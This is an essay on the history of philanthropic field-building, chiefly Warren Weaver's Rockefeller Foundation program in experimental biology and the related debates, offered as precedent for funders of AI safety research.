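# Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan as Precedents for Founding Research Centers and Fields in AI Safety

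## Foundations, program officers and the building of research fields

Private foundations in the United States have funded new areas of research for more than a century. Between the 1930s and the 1990s, the Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan foundations chose subjects, looked for people to lead the work, and funded research programs, fellowships and centers. A center is a research unit with its own director, staff and budget, either inside a university or independent. Funding meant to enlarge a young area of research, and not only to produce particular results, is called field-building.

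Funders of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, have also paid to start centers and draw people into the subject. At least one has looked to the past for guidance: *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) reviewed earlier fields for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Lists of famous grants are a limited guide for such funders. They tend to favor successes, and they leave out details that matter: who chose the subject and the people, how much money was given and in what form, when it stopped, and which parts of the funded work continued afterward.

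### What a private foundation is

The US Internal Revenue Service divides charitable organizations into public charities and private foundations. Public charities include churches, hospitals, universities and organizations that raise money from many sources. A private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually a family or a company, and mostly makes grants to others instead of running its own programs. Usually a donor gives a fortune, trustees invest it, and the foundation spends from the returns. Congress introduced a minimum annual payout in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, and for a foundation that only makes grants the minimum is now 5 percent of investment assets, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation Rules*.

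This arrangement gives a foundation unusual freedom in choosing what to fund. A university department hires people to teach and extend an existing discipline, so a subject that falls between two disciplines may not get a post in any department. A government agency spends money on purposes a legislature has approved. A foundation's trustees have no students or voters to satisfy and need only agree among themselves. Rockefeller's trustees had more room than most. Its charter named only "the well-being of mankind throughout the world", while the Carnegie Corporation kept to the United States and the British Commonwealth, as the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913* explains.

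In July 1913 the trustees of the new Rockefeller Foundation considered a request from the YMCA for help in rebuilding after floods in Ohio. Frederick Gates, a former minister who advised John D. Rockefeller on his giving, argued that the foundation should keep to important projects that were too large for other agencies or that other agencies were unlikely to undertake. The trustees agreed to this rule and turned the YMCA down. *Beyond Charity* (Abrahamson 2013), the foundation's centennial history, presents this as a founding moment. But during the First World War the foundation spent about $22 million on relief, the kind of work it had refused to fund in Ohio.

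The freedom to fund subjects that no agency will touch also depends on trustees' willingness to defend them against political attack. Rockefeller's trustees were considering an institute for economic research when the Ludlow massacre, part of a labor conflict at a Rockefeller-owned company in Colorado, led to public hearings about them. They retreated to medicine and public health. Forty years later a congressman attacked the foundation for its indirect support of Alfred Kinsey's research on human sexuality, and it ended that support after Kinsey had appeared on the cover of *Time*.

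### Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan

New York State chartered the Rockefeller Foundation in May 1913. Its money came from Standard Oil, the company that had made John D. Rockefeller the richest man in the world. According to the foundation, he gave $35 million at the start, $65 million a year later and $82.8 million in 1919. It was still the largest foundation in the world in the 1930s, when it was building its program in biology. Time magazine reported that in 1936 it held $185 million, gave away $11.3 million, or about 6 percent of its assets, and declined 920 applications.

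Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, chartered the Ford Foundation in Michigan in 1936 with a gift of $25,000. Both men died in the 1940s, and their bequests quickly made it the largest foundation in the world. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, asked a panel led by H. Rowan Gaither how to use the money. According to the foundation's timeline, the trustees unanimously approved the panel's advice, which included work on peace, democracy and understanding human conduct. By the mid-1950s Ford had become the first billion-dollar foundation, with four times Rockefeller's assets, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which also holds Ford's records. In December 1955 the foundation committed to selling stock and supporting private higher education on such a scale that people called the episode the "$500 million weekend".

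Alfred P. Sloan Jr., who ran General Motors, founded the Sloan Foundation in 1934. Its remit is narrower than those of the Rockefeller and Ford foundations. It describes its work as research and education in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and economics, and its efforts to start new fields fall within those subjects.

### Who decides

Formally, a foundation's trustees make the decisions. They appoint a president, approve the budget and vote on large grants. But much of the real choice lies with the program officers, who work under the president and choose subjects, find people to fund and recommend grants.

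George Vincent, the Rockefeller Foundation's president, complained in 1925 that it was hard to interest board members in technical proposals when they had a few hours to deal with them. David Edsall, a medical dean who sat on the foundation's International Health Board, thought the staff made such specific recommendations that members avoided offering opinions. William Allen White, a newspaper editor and trustee, felt he belonged to a group of "yes yes" men. In the mid-1930s, a review committee asked for a list of the applications the staff had rejected, along with those it recommended. The request made sense, because an officer who controls which applications reach the board has already made part of the decision.

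The donor's family was a rival center of power. Rockefeller never attended a board meeting, but his son chaired the board until he reached the retirement age in about 1940. Jerome Greene, a trustee who had once run the foundation's daily business, wrote in 1935 that control drifted to those who felt most strongly, chiefly the younger Rockefeller and his paid advisers. Greene blamed the other trustees for failing to use their power, rather than the family for seizing it.

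Rockefeller Foundation officers could make small grants without going to the trustees. Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division, explained the rules in "How Do You Do, Dr. X?", a 1952 memo for new staff. Large grants needed the trustees' approval, but officers could approve up to $10,000 in 1936 dollars, for no more than three years. They could do so within a week, or within an hour if the case was urgent. A single officer could give $500. There was no application form. An officer asked the visitor what he was doing and what he needed, invited a letter, and rarely recommended a grant before somebody had visited the laboratory.

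At Ford, a change of president mattered more than a program officer's advice. In 1965 the officer, Christopher Edley, surveyed civil rights organizations, listed candidates for grants, and urged the foundation to do more on race, a subject its staff regarded as taboo. The president, Henry Heald, resisted and then allowed some modest grants. His successor, McGeorge Bundy, made racial equality a priority in 1966, and by 1970 grants relating to African Americans had risen from 2.5 percent of Ford's domestic program spending to 40 percent.

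### Waiting for requests or going out to look

In responsive grantmaking, a foundation chooses among the requests it receives, while in active grantmaking it decides what should exist and looks for people to create it. Most large foundations do some of each, and Muehlhauser found that the balance differed greatly among the fields he studied.

In 1936 Weaver and Raymond Fosdick, then the foundation's incoming president, described where Rockefeller's applications came from. Most came from people who had read about the foundation in a newspaper or an annual report, and officers quickly turned most of them away. Others arrived through committees of scientists. A committee on radiation, for example, published an invitation for proposals, reviewed them and sent its recommendations to the foundation. The rest grew out of the officers' own travels. In the three years to March 1936, the biology program's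 staff made 531 visits to 312 laboratories and institutions in Europe and called on more than 75 institutions in the United States, many of them several times.

Foundations have the strongest case for seeking out grantees when a subject is new, because people who hold no post in it and do not know that anyone would fund it seldom apply. One objection is that this gives foundations too much control. Philip Mechem, a law professor who was president of the Association of American Law Schools, told its members in 1958 that Ford's money was steering legal education. He compared the grantee to a donkey that follows a carrot wherever the person holding it wants. Mechem was defending an established profession that had its own goals. His objection is weaker where no profession exists yet, but regains its force if one foundation remains the only funder for long. Abrahamson adds that announcing a precise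 program cuts down the flood of requests a foundation receives, but also discourages people whose projects its staff had not imagined.

### The terms of a grant

A project grant pays a named researcher or team to do specified work over a few years. An institutional grant goes to a university, department or center, which decides how to spend it. After a reorganization in 1928, Rockefeller shifted from favoring large institutional gifts to favoring smaller grants for selected lines of research. Roger Greene, Jerome's brother and head of the foundation's work in China, objected at the time. He argued that judging many small grants at the edge of knowledge would take a large expert staff, whereas a few people could manage unrestricted gifts to a handful of top universities. His point about cost was sound, but it assumes that the universities would spend the money on the subjects the funder had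 in mind.

Project grants also leave someone else to pay for buildings and administration. By the 1950s universities were adding a charge for this overhead, which MIT estimated at 15 to 25 percent of a project's direct cost. Dean Rusk, by then president of the Rockefeller Foundation, feared that administrators would propose mediocre research to pay the heating bill.

The funder must then decide whether to back a chosen leader or hold an open call. Wickliffe Rose, who ran a sister Rockefeller fund for science in the 1920s, visited leading scientists, picked those he found most inspiring and productive, and paid for promising students to work under them. He called this "making the peaks higher". This method is quick but depends heavily on one person's contacts. An open call can reach people no officer has met, but it needs enough applicants to choose from and reviewers who understand the subject,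 which may not yet have any experts.

Funders also choose whether to house the work in a university or a new institution. Rockefeller money paid for a freestanding institute for medical research in 1901 and, in 1918, a school of public health inside Johns Hopkins University. A university provides students, degrees and a reputation, but its committees may not welcome the new unit. A new institution can hire whom it likes, but its founder may find it hard to withdraw. Rockefeller pledged $600,000 in 1890 to help create the University of Chicago. By his last gift, in 1910, he had given $35 million, and the expectation that he would cover a budget he did not control had frustrated him for years.

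That experience lies behind the argument over endowments. Unlike a fixed-term grant, an endowment is a capital sum whose income supports the grantee indefinitely. Gates disliked endowments because the funder loses its say in how the institution behaves. Supporters valued that independence because it let the grantee plan beyond the next renewal. In 1934, Rockefeller's trustees allowed recipients of existing gifts to use the income for a related purpose after ten years and to spend the principal as well after fifty. An endowed center can therefore survive its funder's change of mind, but it can also drift away from the subject it was founded to study.

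A funder's exit is the end of its support, planned or not. The exit is a handoff if another payer takes over, such as a government, a university or a second foundation. Rockefeller's leaders wanted handoffs from the beginning, and Jerome Greene warned in his 1913 guidelines against permanent support and against paying more than half of an organization's budget. Handoffs often followed. The US Department of Agriculture built a national system of county agents on farm demonstrations that a Rockefeller board had started. After 1945 the federal government took over much of the support of basic science, and the new World Health Organization took on a global role like the one the foundation's health division had played until it closed in 1951. These successors had their own reasons for stepping in, so it is hard to say how much of the handoff the foundation arranged and how much was luck.

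### What would have happened anyway

The same difficulty affects any claim that a foundation built a field. The effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

A foundation's effect on a field depends on how the field would have grown without its money. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field begins with no researchers and would add ten a year on its own, reaching 100 in ten years. A foundation spends $20 million, and the field reaches 100 in six years and then stays at that size. After ten years the field has 100 researchers, as it would have had without the foundation, so the effect of the money was to get the field to that size four years sooner, and crediting the foundation with all 100 researchers would be a mistake.

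One can measure the value of that time in researcher-years, each equal to one person working for one year. Without the grants, the field does 500 researcher-years of work over the decade (an average of 50 people for ten years). With them, it does 300 in the first six years and 400 in the next four, a total of 700. The grants therefore add 200 researcher-years, at a cost of $100,000 each. The visitor, who credits the foundation with all 700, would put the cost of each below $29,000.

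The estimate also depends heavily on a guess about the year in which the field would have reached 100 people unaided, which nobody can observe. If it would have taken seven years instead of ten, the gain shrinks to 50 researcher-years and the price of each rises to $400,000. Timing can matter more than the total. In year six the field has 100 people instead of 60, and if governments or companies make a lasting decision that year, the extra 40 may be worth more than the same number later. This is especially relevant to AI safety funders who expect powerful systems soon.

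The guess is harder still because a grant can affect whether other people give. It may persuade them to give, as Rockefeller intended when it offered Wellesley College $750,000 after a fire in 1914, on condition that the college raise the rest of a $2 million campaign. It may also lead them to keep their money, because a rich foundation already seems to be taking care of the subject. Abrahamson notes both effects.

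Rockefeller's officers had no method for settling such questions. They visited grantees, asked other scientists in the same discipline and wrote long memoranda. This helped them judge whether the work was good, but not whether it would have gone ahead without their support. In the late 1930s Fosdick wrote to Alan Gregg, who directed the medical sciences division, wondering whether the $160 million spent so far had made a difference. The best evidence would have been what became of the applicants the foundation turned away and how similar subjects fared in places where it did not spend.

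## Rockefeller and Warren Weaver: managing a research program, 1932–1951

From the early 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation ran a program that applied the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry to biology. The program's director, Warren Weaver, chose the lines of research, looked for scientists to pursue them and paid for the work through grants to named researchers. The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), called this role "manager of science" and traced it through the foundation's internal papers. Historians dispute how much credit the program deserves for molecular biology, the study of life through its molecules, but the foundation's papers show fairly clearly how Weaver got the job, how he picked projects and why the money eventually went elsewhere.

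### Buildings and endowments in the 1920s

During the 1920s the Rockefeller boards gave a great deal of money to science but tried not to choose the research. Their conservative trustees worried that the public would accuse them of using a private fortune to dictate to scientists. So the boards gave to institutions, mostly for buildings and endowment, and let them decide what to study. Individual scientists could apply for fellowships, but committees of the National Research Council, an organization of American scientists, picked the winners. Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* reports that in 1916 the Rockefeller Foundation had refused a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science even $50,000 for individual research grants.

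Wickliffe Rose's idea of making the peaks higher suited this caution. He expected the strongest universities to serve as models for their regions and ordinary competition to improve or eliminate the others. His International Education Board gave $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929. Only 1.6 percent went directly to research, and two institutions received 98 percent of the part spent in the United States. The General Education Board, which Rose also ran, gave $12.2 million, with 1.1 percent marked for research and 98 percent going to nine institutions. The largest gift was $6 million to the California Institute of Technology for a 200-inch telescope.

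Within a few years American universities had grown too large for this policy. By the mid-1920s eight private universities had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million, and state legislatures were giving the large public universities as much each year as an endowment of $100 million to $200 million would have earned. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s lawyer, told Rockefeller in 1927 that the boards' money was now "relatively insignificant" beside such sums. He thought it could still improve the quality of higher education, but not its quantity. The boards had helped bring this about by pressing colleges for two decades to raise their standards, which required more money.

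The boards also hindered one another. Richard Pearce, who ran the foundation's medical education division, suggested that it support physics, chemistry and biology, because medicine depended on them. The trustees replied that existing work would take all its money for ten years, and the three sciences later went to Rose's new board instead. The foundation's president, George Vincent, had too little authority to settle disputes among officers who guarded their own budgets.

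In 1928 Fosdick reorganized the boards, moving most of their work into a single foundation whose divisions matched the broad branches of university learning. Its new aim was "the advancement of knowledge", and it would decide for itself which university research to fund. Rose, who regarded grants for an individual's project as charity for academics, opposed the plan and retired that year. The foundation now needed a new kind of employee to judge research proposals and keep in touch with many small projects.

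The foundation's earlier spending pattern lasted a few years longer. Of the $11.9 million it spent on the natural sciences from 1929 to 1932, 67 percent went to capital investment. Individual research grants came to $368,000, and most of them went to Europeans Rose had known.

### A mathematician in charge of biology

The foundation had trouble filling the natural sciences post. Max Mason, a mathematical physicist, held it until he became the foundation's president. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, took over in September 1930 and proposed supporting the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned within a year. Mason then looked for a physical scientist. Arthur Lamb, a chemist at Harvard, showed some interest but did not want to give up research.

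In the fall of 1931 Mason turned to Weaver, his former student and colleague at the University of Wisconsin. The two had written a textbook on electromagnetism together, and Weaver now chaired Wisconsin's mathematics department. *Warren Weaver*, the mathematician Mina Rees's 1987 memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, describes the interview in New York. The trustees asked Weaver what the foundation should support. He answered that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and he urged a long-term program to bring the methods and machines of the physical sciences to biological problems. He also told them that he was the wrong man to run it, since he had no training as a biologist. They offered him the job anyway. He accepted, believing that he lacked the creative spark of a good researcher and had already risen about as far as he could in mathematics. The trustees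 elected him in January 1932.

Chance and acquaintance therefore played a large part in the choice of subject. Kohler concludes that the choice was still open between 1929 and 1932, and that under someone else the division might have taken up forestry, agriculture or medicine. Weaver's idea was not original, since geneticists, embryologists and hormone researchers were already predicting that chemistry would transform their subjects, and several physicists expected a revolution in biology. But because Weaver belonged to none of the biological disciplines, he thought about large problems that people from several of them might work on together. This appealed to the trustees, who suspected that university disciplines had become too narrow.

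Weaver explained his reasoning more fully in "A Quarter Century in the Natural Sciences", in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*. Before 1900, he argued, physics had advanced by studying two quantities at a time, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. Physicists then learned to handle billions of quantities through statistics, much as an insurer can predict how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. Living things fall between these extremes, because a few dozen quantities may matter and all affect each other. One can study a watch spring on its own, but there is much less to learn from a heart outside its animal. Weaver thought the physical sciences would keep advancing without special help, so extra money would do more good in biology. This is a sound way to choose a subject, because it takes into account what would happen without the grant. However,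 he adapted the passage from a chapter published in 1947, and his reasoning in 1932 may have been less neat.

Weaver's first detailed plan, in the autumn of 1932, covered far more than biology. Its main sections were the mathematics, physics and chemistry of living processes; the same sciences applied to the earth and atmosphere; genetics; and quantitative psychology. Smaller sections covered the structure of matter, physical and colloidal chemistry, and the theory of probability. Mason cut psychology and all the smaller sections. He kept earth science but made clear that he considered it marginal, and the trustees dropped it in 1934. He also ruled that every project had to serve the program directly, however interesting it was. Weaver was left with "vital processes" (the physics and chemistry of living things) and lost most of the fields he knew best.

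The Depression was one reason for the cuts. The foundation's income fell from 6.59 percent of the book value of its securities in 1929 to 4.21 percent in 1933, and the crash had made it a bad time to sell them. Scientists were also on the defensive because some people blamed physics and chemistry for mass unemployment and proposed a moratorium on research. Weaver used this mood to argue that people had learned to control machines before they understood themselves, and that biology and psychology needed to catch up.

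The reduced plan overlapped with that of Alan Gregg, whose medical sciences division was building a program in psychiatry and brain research. For a time he and Weaver presented their work to the trustees as one program, "psychobiology", which included hormones, vitamins, sex, heredity and the chemistry of nerves. Kohler thinks the arrangement may have saved Weaver's division. Gregg's work promised benefits to patients, and Weaver could fund basic biochemistry as preparation for it.

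It also encouraged Weaver to promise too much. In a report of February 1934 he asked whether scientists could bring sex "under rational control", cure the disorders of the glands and learn to breed "superior men". The last was a eugenic hope, and Rockefeller money had already paid for research on racial hybrids in the 1920s. The projects Weaver funded were much more modest.

### How the project grant worked

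Weaver originally planned to combine several kinds of support rather than depend on project grants. Fellowships trained young scientists, but committees of experts would choose the fellows. Grants of $100 to $1,000 could help former fellows in their first jobs but were awkward to administer. Larger grants to university research committees needed few foundation staff, but the committees would decide how to spend the money. The financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 led the foundation to suspend the institutional grants and the scattered small ones, and Weaver turned to grants of medium size.

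These grants averaged about $6,700 a year and usually ran for three years, or about $20,000 in all. Each paid a person or a team for a planned piece of work, typically one in which physical scientists and biologists would apply a new physical technique to a biological problem. The university paid the overheads. Kohler notes that the size suited the trustees, who would have complained that smaller grants scattered the money and that larger ones were extravagant. This form of grant also let Weaver decide on each piece of research before it began, which officers could not do with the 1920s grants.

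The natural sciences division had made five project grants by the end of 1933. A year later it had selected 39:

| Field | Projects by the end of 1934 |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry and biophysics | 16 |
| Physiology and embryology | 10 |
| Endocrinology (hormones) and nutrition | 7 |
| Genetics | 6 |

Of the 39, 31 were in the United States and eight were in Europe, six of those in biochemistry. At the average rate, all 39 would have cost about $260,000 a year, while the division had started with a total budget of roughly $2 million a year. Some of the difference went to winding up the programs of the 1920s, a cost that peaked in 1934 and 1935.

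One grant went to The Svedberg, a Swedish chemist at Uppsala, to develop the ultracentrifuge for use in biochemistry. A centrifuge spins a liquid so that the heavier particles move outward. Svedberg's machine spun fast enough to move protein molecules, and he could work out their weight from how they moved. Foundation money later helped build several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. According to Rees, a paper Weaver had written with Mason in 1924 turned out to contain the basic mathematical theory of such machines. Knowing the theory made him a better judge of the proposal, though it may also have made him fonder of it than a biologist would have been.

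Harold Urey, the chemist who discovered heavy hydrogen, received another of the grants in 1934 with a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University. Heavy hydrogen behaves almost like ordinary hydrogen in chemical reactions, but a researcher can distinguish the two with an instrument, and so can build heavy hydrogen into a nutrient, feed it to an animal and find out where the hydrogen ends up. Before such tracers, biochemists could compare what entered the body with what left it but had much more trouble following a substance in between. Hans Clarke and Rudolf Schoenheimer developed this work at Columbia with particular success. A similar grant brought together the physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George von Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh in Copenhagen to use radioactive isotopes in physiology.

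At first Weaver relied on the National Research Council's committees to advise him and to run parts of the program, including research on sex and on the effects of radiation. As he learned the subject and met more people in it, he began to look for applicants himself. The committees did less of the work, and when he considered creating six more, he intended them only to survey a field and suggest names. He often traveled to visit universities and laboratories. His 1935 diary includes the itinerary of a European trip that took up most of May, according to Empire ADC, a guide to archives in New York State. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the officers picked out researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems.

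Few of the people who received Weaver's project grants in biochemistry and biophysics were biochemists in the usual academic sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were largely absent. Most were chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and biologists. An open competition judged by senior biochemists would probably have chosen differently. But Weaver's method had few checks, because trustees trained in law or business could not tell whether an officer had brought them the best proposals, and before 1937 they received little explanation in advance.

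### The 1934 review

In December 1933 the trustees approved the program and, at the same meeting, appointed a committee to review the whole foundation. Fosdick chaired it and wrote its report. Ernest Hopkins, the president of Dartmouth College, was the most alarmed of the trustees. He pointed to unemployment, bread lines and juvenile crime, and doubted that it was wise to invest in knowledge for a distant future when civilization might not last that long. He wanted to put a large part of the foundation's money into the study of crime.

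Fosdick needed a panel of experts to advise him on the natural sciences. Mason nominated academic biologists, but Fosdick made Simon Flexner the chairman. Flexner directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, which had its own endowment, and Kohler suspects that Fosdick chose Flexner because he was known to be unsympathetic to the foundation's programs.

Flexner attacked the program on several grounds. He argued that any plan would shut out some kinds of research and draw scientists into others for the money. He thought using physical and chemical methods in biology was neither new nor a program, since anybody might use such tools. He found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should have so much say over biology and medicine, and he doubted Weaver's competence to run the work. He also thought Mason and Weaver were so taken with their idea that they might have pressed it on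 laboratories. He told Fosdick that as a trustee he would have approved parts of the program but not the whole, because some projects seemed to have been included because they fit the scheme rather than because they were likely to succeed.

Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, disliked planning on principle. He asked for less coordination and "more scientific opportunism". He argued that when outsiders set the problems, researchers begin to compete for visible results as if they were in business. William Howell, a retired physiologist from Johns Hopkins, also feared for scientists' independence but did not want the foundation simply to follow scientific fashion. He suggested that it set long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to pursue them, a policy close to Rose's.

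Flexner was defending the way he ran his own institute. He chose the heads of departments and then let them work on whatever basic problems they thought important. They had no students to teach and could work across disciplines. Weaver also wanted the best scientists, but only within fields he had selected in advance. Under the division's 1933 program statement, interest in a field would come first, and the foundation would then look for leading people and institutions within it.

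Each method protects against a different mistake. A department head who is free to change direction can follow an unplanned discovery and has no reason to bend a proposal to please a foundation officer. But an institute can employ only a few people, its costs continue every year, and a poor choice of head is hard to undo. Weaver could work with scientists at dozens of universities, which paid for their buildings, and could let a grant run out if the project disappointed him. His method would work badly if he picked the wrong field or could not tell good work from bad, and Flexner believed both were likely.

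Fosdick was not impressed by the panel's reports. He took from them a general feeling that the program was good if properly limited, and attributed the rest to old disputes over institutes versus universities and planned versus unplanned research, which he thought had been settled in 1928. He also had doubts of his own, and in March 1934 had invited Weaver to his home and warned him against overselling the program to the trustees and against supporting projects that looked "bizarre" or "esoteric".

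He then asked David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school and a trustee, for an informal opinion. Edsall's answer carried particular weight because he agreed with the program's premise and had predicted that physical science would produce major advances in biology and medicine over the next generation. But he found Mason's and Weaver's claims too optimistic, and colleagues he consulted had not changed his mind. He expected a slow accumulation of knowledge that might prove profoundly important after a few decades, and saw no reliable evidence that large sums would bring quick results. He favored paying for promising projects, including expensive or risky ones, and advised against rushing into a comprehensive plan. Kohler believes he was thinking of hormone research, where the isolation of the sex hormones had set off commercial excitement and claims of miraculous cures.

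In his report, completed in December 1934, Fosdick warned about the foundation's own power. If a foundation announces an interest in anthropology or astronomy, he wrote, many institutions will become eager to study it. Its money gives it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour", and its trustees may choose badly despite good intentions. He feared that the foundation had become too enthusiastic about research and wanted it to give more attention to spreading and applying knowledge. The draft also included a statement that the foundation would not promote research as an end in itself, but this was cut before the trustees adopted the report.

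Even so, Fosdick did not seriously consider stopping. The foundation's income was limited and universities were much richer, so it could matter only if it concentrated its money, and somebody had to choose where that money went. He answered Flexner's complaint about power by demanding tact and skepticism from the officers, and Edsall's complaint about haste with a smaller and more selective program. The trustees ruled out larger budgets and big projects, and told the officers to close down the older programs as quickly as the foundation's obligations and dignity allowed. They also reduced fellowships outside the chosen fields, ended the research grants that universities could spend as they liked, and urged Weaver to call his program "experimental biology" instead of "vital processes".

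These cuts strengthened the officers. Almost all the money the trustees cut had been controlled by others, such as university committees or the National Research Council, and the project grants stayed. The review had begun with doubts about planning, but it left Weaver in charge of a larger share of the remaining money. The critics did have a point about hormones, however. In 1937, after Fosdick became president, he moved hormones, nutrition and sex research to Gregg's division. Weaver was rather relieved, because these subjects were no longer fashionable by then. He immediately asked for organic and physical chemistry in their place.

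### Where to invest

By the later 1930s Weaver had a fairly consistent set of tests for choosing a field to fund. He looked for one that had already had some success but had much more to offer. A field that needed years of investment first was a poor choice for a foundation whose trustees wanted to see results, and a field with plenty of money would gain little from more. He also wanted the foundation to have something particular to contribute, usually a new technique from physics or chemistry.

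Biochemistry met all these criteria. It had established departments, clear problems, good laboratories and a supply of recruits, but few of its researchers used the new physical instruments. Cell physiology and genetics looked nearly as promising. Weaver saw that biophysics had no agreed set of problems, few outstanding researchers and hardly any university departments, though it would seem the more natural subject for a physicist who wanted to change biology. He wrote in 1938 that able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession that gave them little chance of a permanent job. To build the field, a funder would have had to endow professorships, construct laboratories and train people systematically, which the foundation was unwilling to do. Weaver instead recommended biophysics to a newer foundation, as a subject for donors with faith and patience.

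That decision limits what someone who wants to create a field from nothing can learn from the program. Weaver steered existing disciplines and drew on people and laboratories that universities already paid for. Where those did not exist, he judged project grants insufficient and did not try to create a field.

Embryology was small but healthy, and Weaver let it stay small because he expected chemical and X-ray methods to become useful there only later. Nutrition was important to the public, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it, so he limited his support to the biochemistry of vitamins. He saw the genetics of mammals as a long-range opportunity that would require heavy investment in equipment and staff.

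Despite his tests, Weaver would fund a weak field when its weakness held back other work. He thought American organic chemists knew too little about the structure of natural substances and that the country had only a handful of leaders in the subject. Biologists needed that knowledge, so he supported European chemists such as Robert Robinson at Oxford. As the economy improved, he also looked for larger grants to make to institutions, including one for Oxford's departments of organic and physical chemistry.

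Weaver was fairly candid about results. In 1936 he wrote that a considerable part of the money had added to the quantity of research in the chosen fields without changing its nature. He thought the real success was a smaller number of projects that he believed would not have happened without the program, including the work of Linus Pauling and of William Astbury, who used X-rays to study large biological molecules. This was the right distinction, although he was judging projects he had chosen himself. In a second review, in 1938, outside experts approved enthusiastically, but this is weaker evidence than the first review because this time Weaver guided the committee himself.

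That year the foundation's annual report opened its natural sciences section with sixteen pages headed "Molecular Biology", probably the first use of the term.

### The move to agriculture

The Archive Center dates the experimental biology initiative from 1933 to 1951. By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a scale the foundation could not match, and Weaver drew up the foundation's plan for leaving the field. He urged it to turn to agriculture, where plant breeders could use the new biology to increase the food supply. He already had some experience there, because the foundation had been working in agriculture since the early 1940s.

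The foundation withdrew less abruptly than the dates suggest. In 1958 it was still making grants for genetics, biochemistry and crystallography at Oxford, Brussels, Lund and elsewhere, and Weaver still described the 1933 program as in force. Between 1932 and the end of 1958 the foundation appropriated about $88 million for the program, including about $49 million for experimental biology and nearly a third of the total for agriculture. Less than 8 percent went to buildings and endowment, compared with almost all of the funding in the 1920s.

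In biology the foundation had mostly paid university researchers to follow their own projects, but in agriculture it sent its own scientists to Mexico, Colombia, Chile and India to breed better crops. This work led to the high-yielding grains of the "green revolution" and answered the old complaint that the foundation was neglecting human needs. It also required a large permanent staff, which Weaver's biology program had never had.

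The handoff of the biology program went well, in that richer funders arrived and the officers noticed and moved on. The Archive Center attributes the funders' arrival to the field's rapid progress. That can be only part of the explanation, because federal money after 1945 went to basic science generally, not only to the subjects Rockefeller had chosen.

The government also adopted some of the foundation's methods. Kohler points out that Isaiah Bowman's first design for a national science foundation, in 1945, was almost a copy of the Rockefeller Foundation. Vannevar Bush ignored most of Bowman's plan when he drew up his own, but he too preferred grants to the contracts his wartime research office had used. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health went on to make enormous numbers of project grants to university scientists. But they relied on panels of other scientists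 to judge proposals, and they were so large that individual officers had much less freedom than Weaver had in awarding grants.

Weaver retired in 1959 and became vice president of the Sloan Foundation. By then he may have been less sure of the program's premise. In a letter from his years with the Sloan-Kettering Institute, a New York cancer research center, he doubted whether biologists should follow physicists in explaining a whole through its parts, according to the National Library of Medicine.

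The Rockefeller Foundation returned to molecular biology in 1984 with a program to apply it to rice. Plant scientists knew far less about rice than about other staple crops, and no one had yet mapped its DNA. The officers again sought out well-qualified laboratories, some of them reluctant, and persuaded them to work on rice. The first map came in 1988. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part by the time the program ended in 2000.

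### A small grant for artificial intelligence

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, asked Weaver to fund a summer meeting on machines that could think. Weaver had written a book on the theory of communication with one of McCarthy's partners in the proposal, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. But according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), both Weaver and Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's biological and medical research, were skeptical. Weaver left the decision to Morison, who pressed McCarthy and Shannon to invite a wider range of people.

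McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people and gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy asked for $13,500. In a letter of November 30, 1955, now held by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He called the grant "a modest gamble" on a subject that his colleagues found challenging but hard to grasp. It mainly covered the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies such as IBM paid their own researchers.

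The Dartmouth workshop took place in the summer of 1956, and the foundation did not build a program on it. Weaver's tests for a field would have given reason for caution, since artificial intelligence had no departments, no settled methods and hardly any recognized leaders. The money to build the field came from the US Defense Department, which from 1962 supported large centers at MIT, Carnegie Tech and Stanford through its Advanced Research Projects Agency. One of the agency's programs at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on artificial intelligence, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant every year.

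## Did Rockefeller money create molecular biology?

Many writers on philanthropy believe it did. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* says the foundation established the new science "almost singlehandedly". FreakTakes' *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026) says Weaver "bootstrapped" the field into existence over twenty years. The Rockefeller Foundation credits him with successfully launching a new field. Historians have debated such claims since 1982, when Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation had contributed much less to the discipline than her colleagues believed.

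They disagree partly about what it means to found a field. A funder can persuade physicists and chemists to study living things without founding a discipline, whose members share problems, methods and a name, and hold posts in their own institutes. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, dates the first phase to roughly 1930 to 1950, when researchers applied new physical techniques to proteins and genes. In the next phase, from 1950 to 1970, they worked out the structure of DNA and the genetic code, and molecular biology became a discipline. Weaver's program belongs almost entirely to the first phase.

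### The name, the instruments and the people

The foundation has a good claim to the name "molecular biology" because of its 1938 report. The report applied the term to a group of studies that used delicate modern techniques, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Warren Weaver Quotes*. According to Infoplease's *molecular biology*, William Astbury, the X-ray researcher at Leeds, first used the term in its present sense in 1950, for biology mainly concerned with molecules. Over the next two decades, researchers took up the label when they wanted to be seen as part of a new movement.

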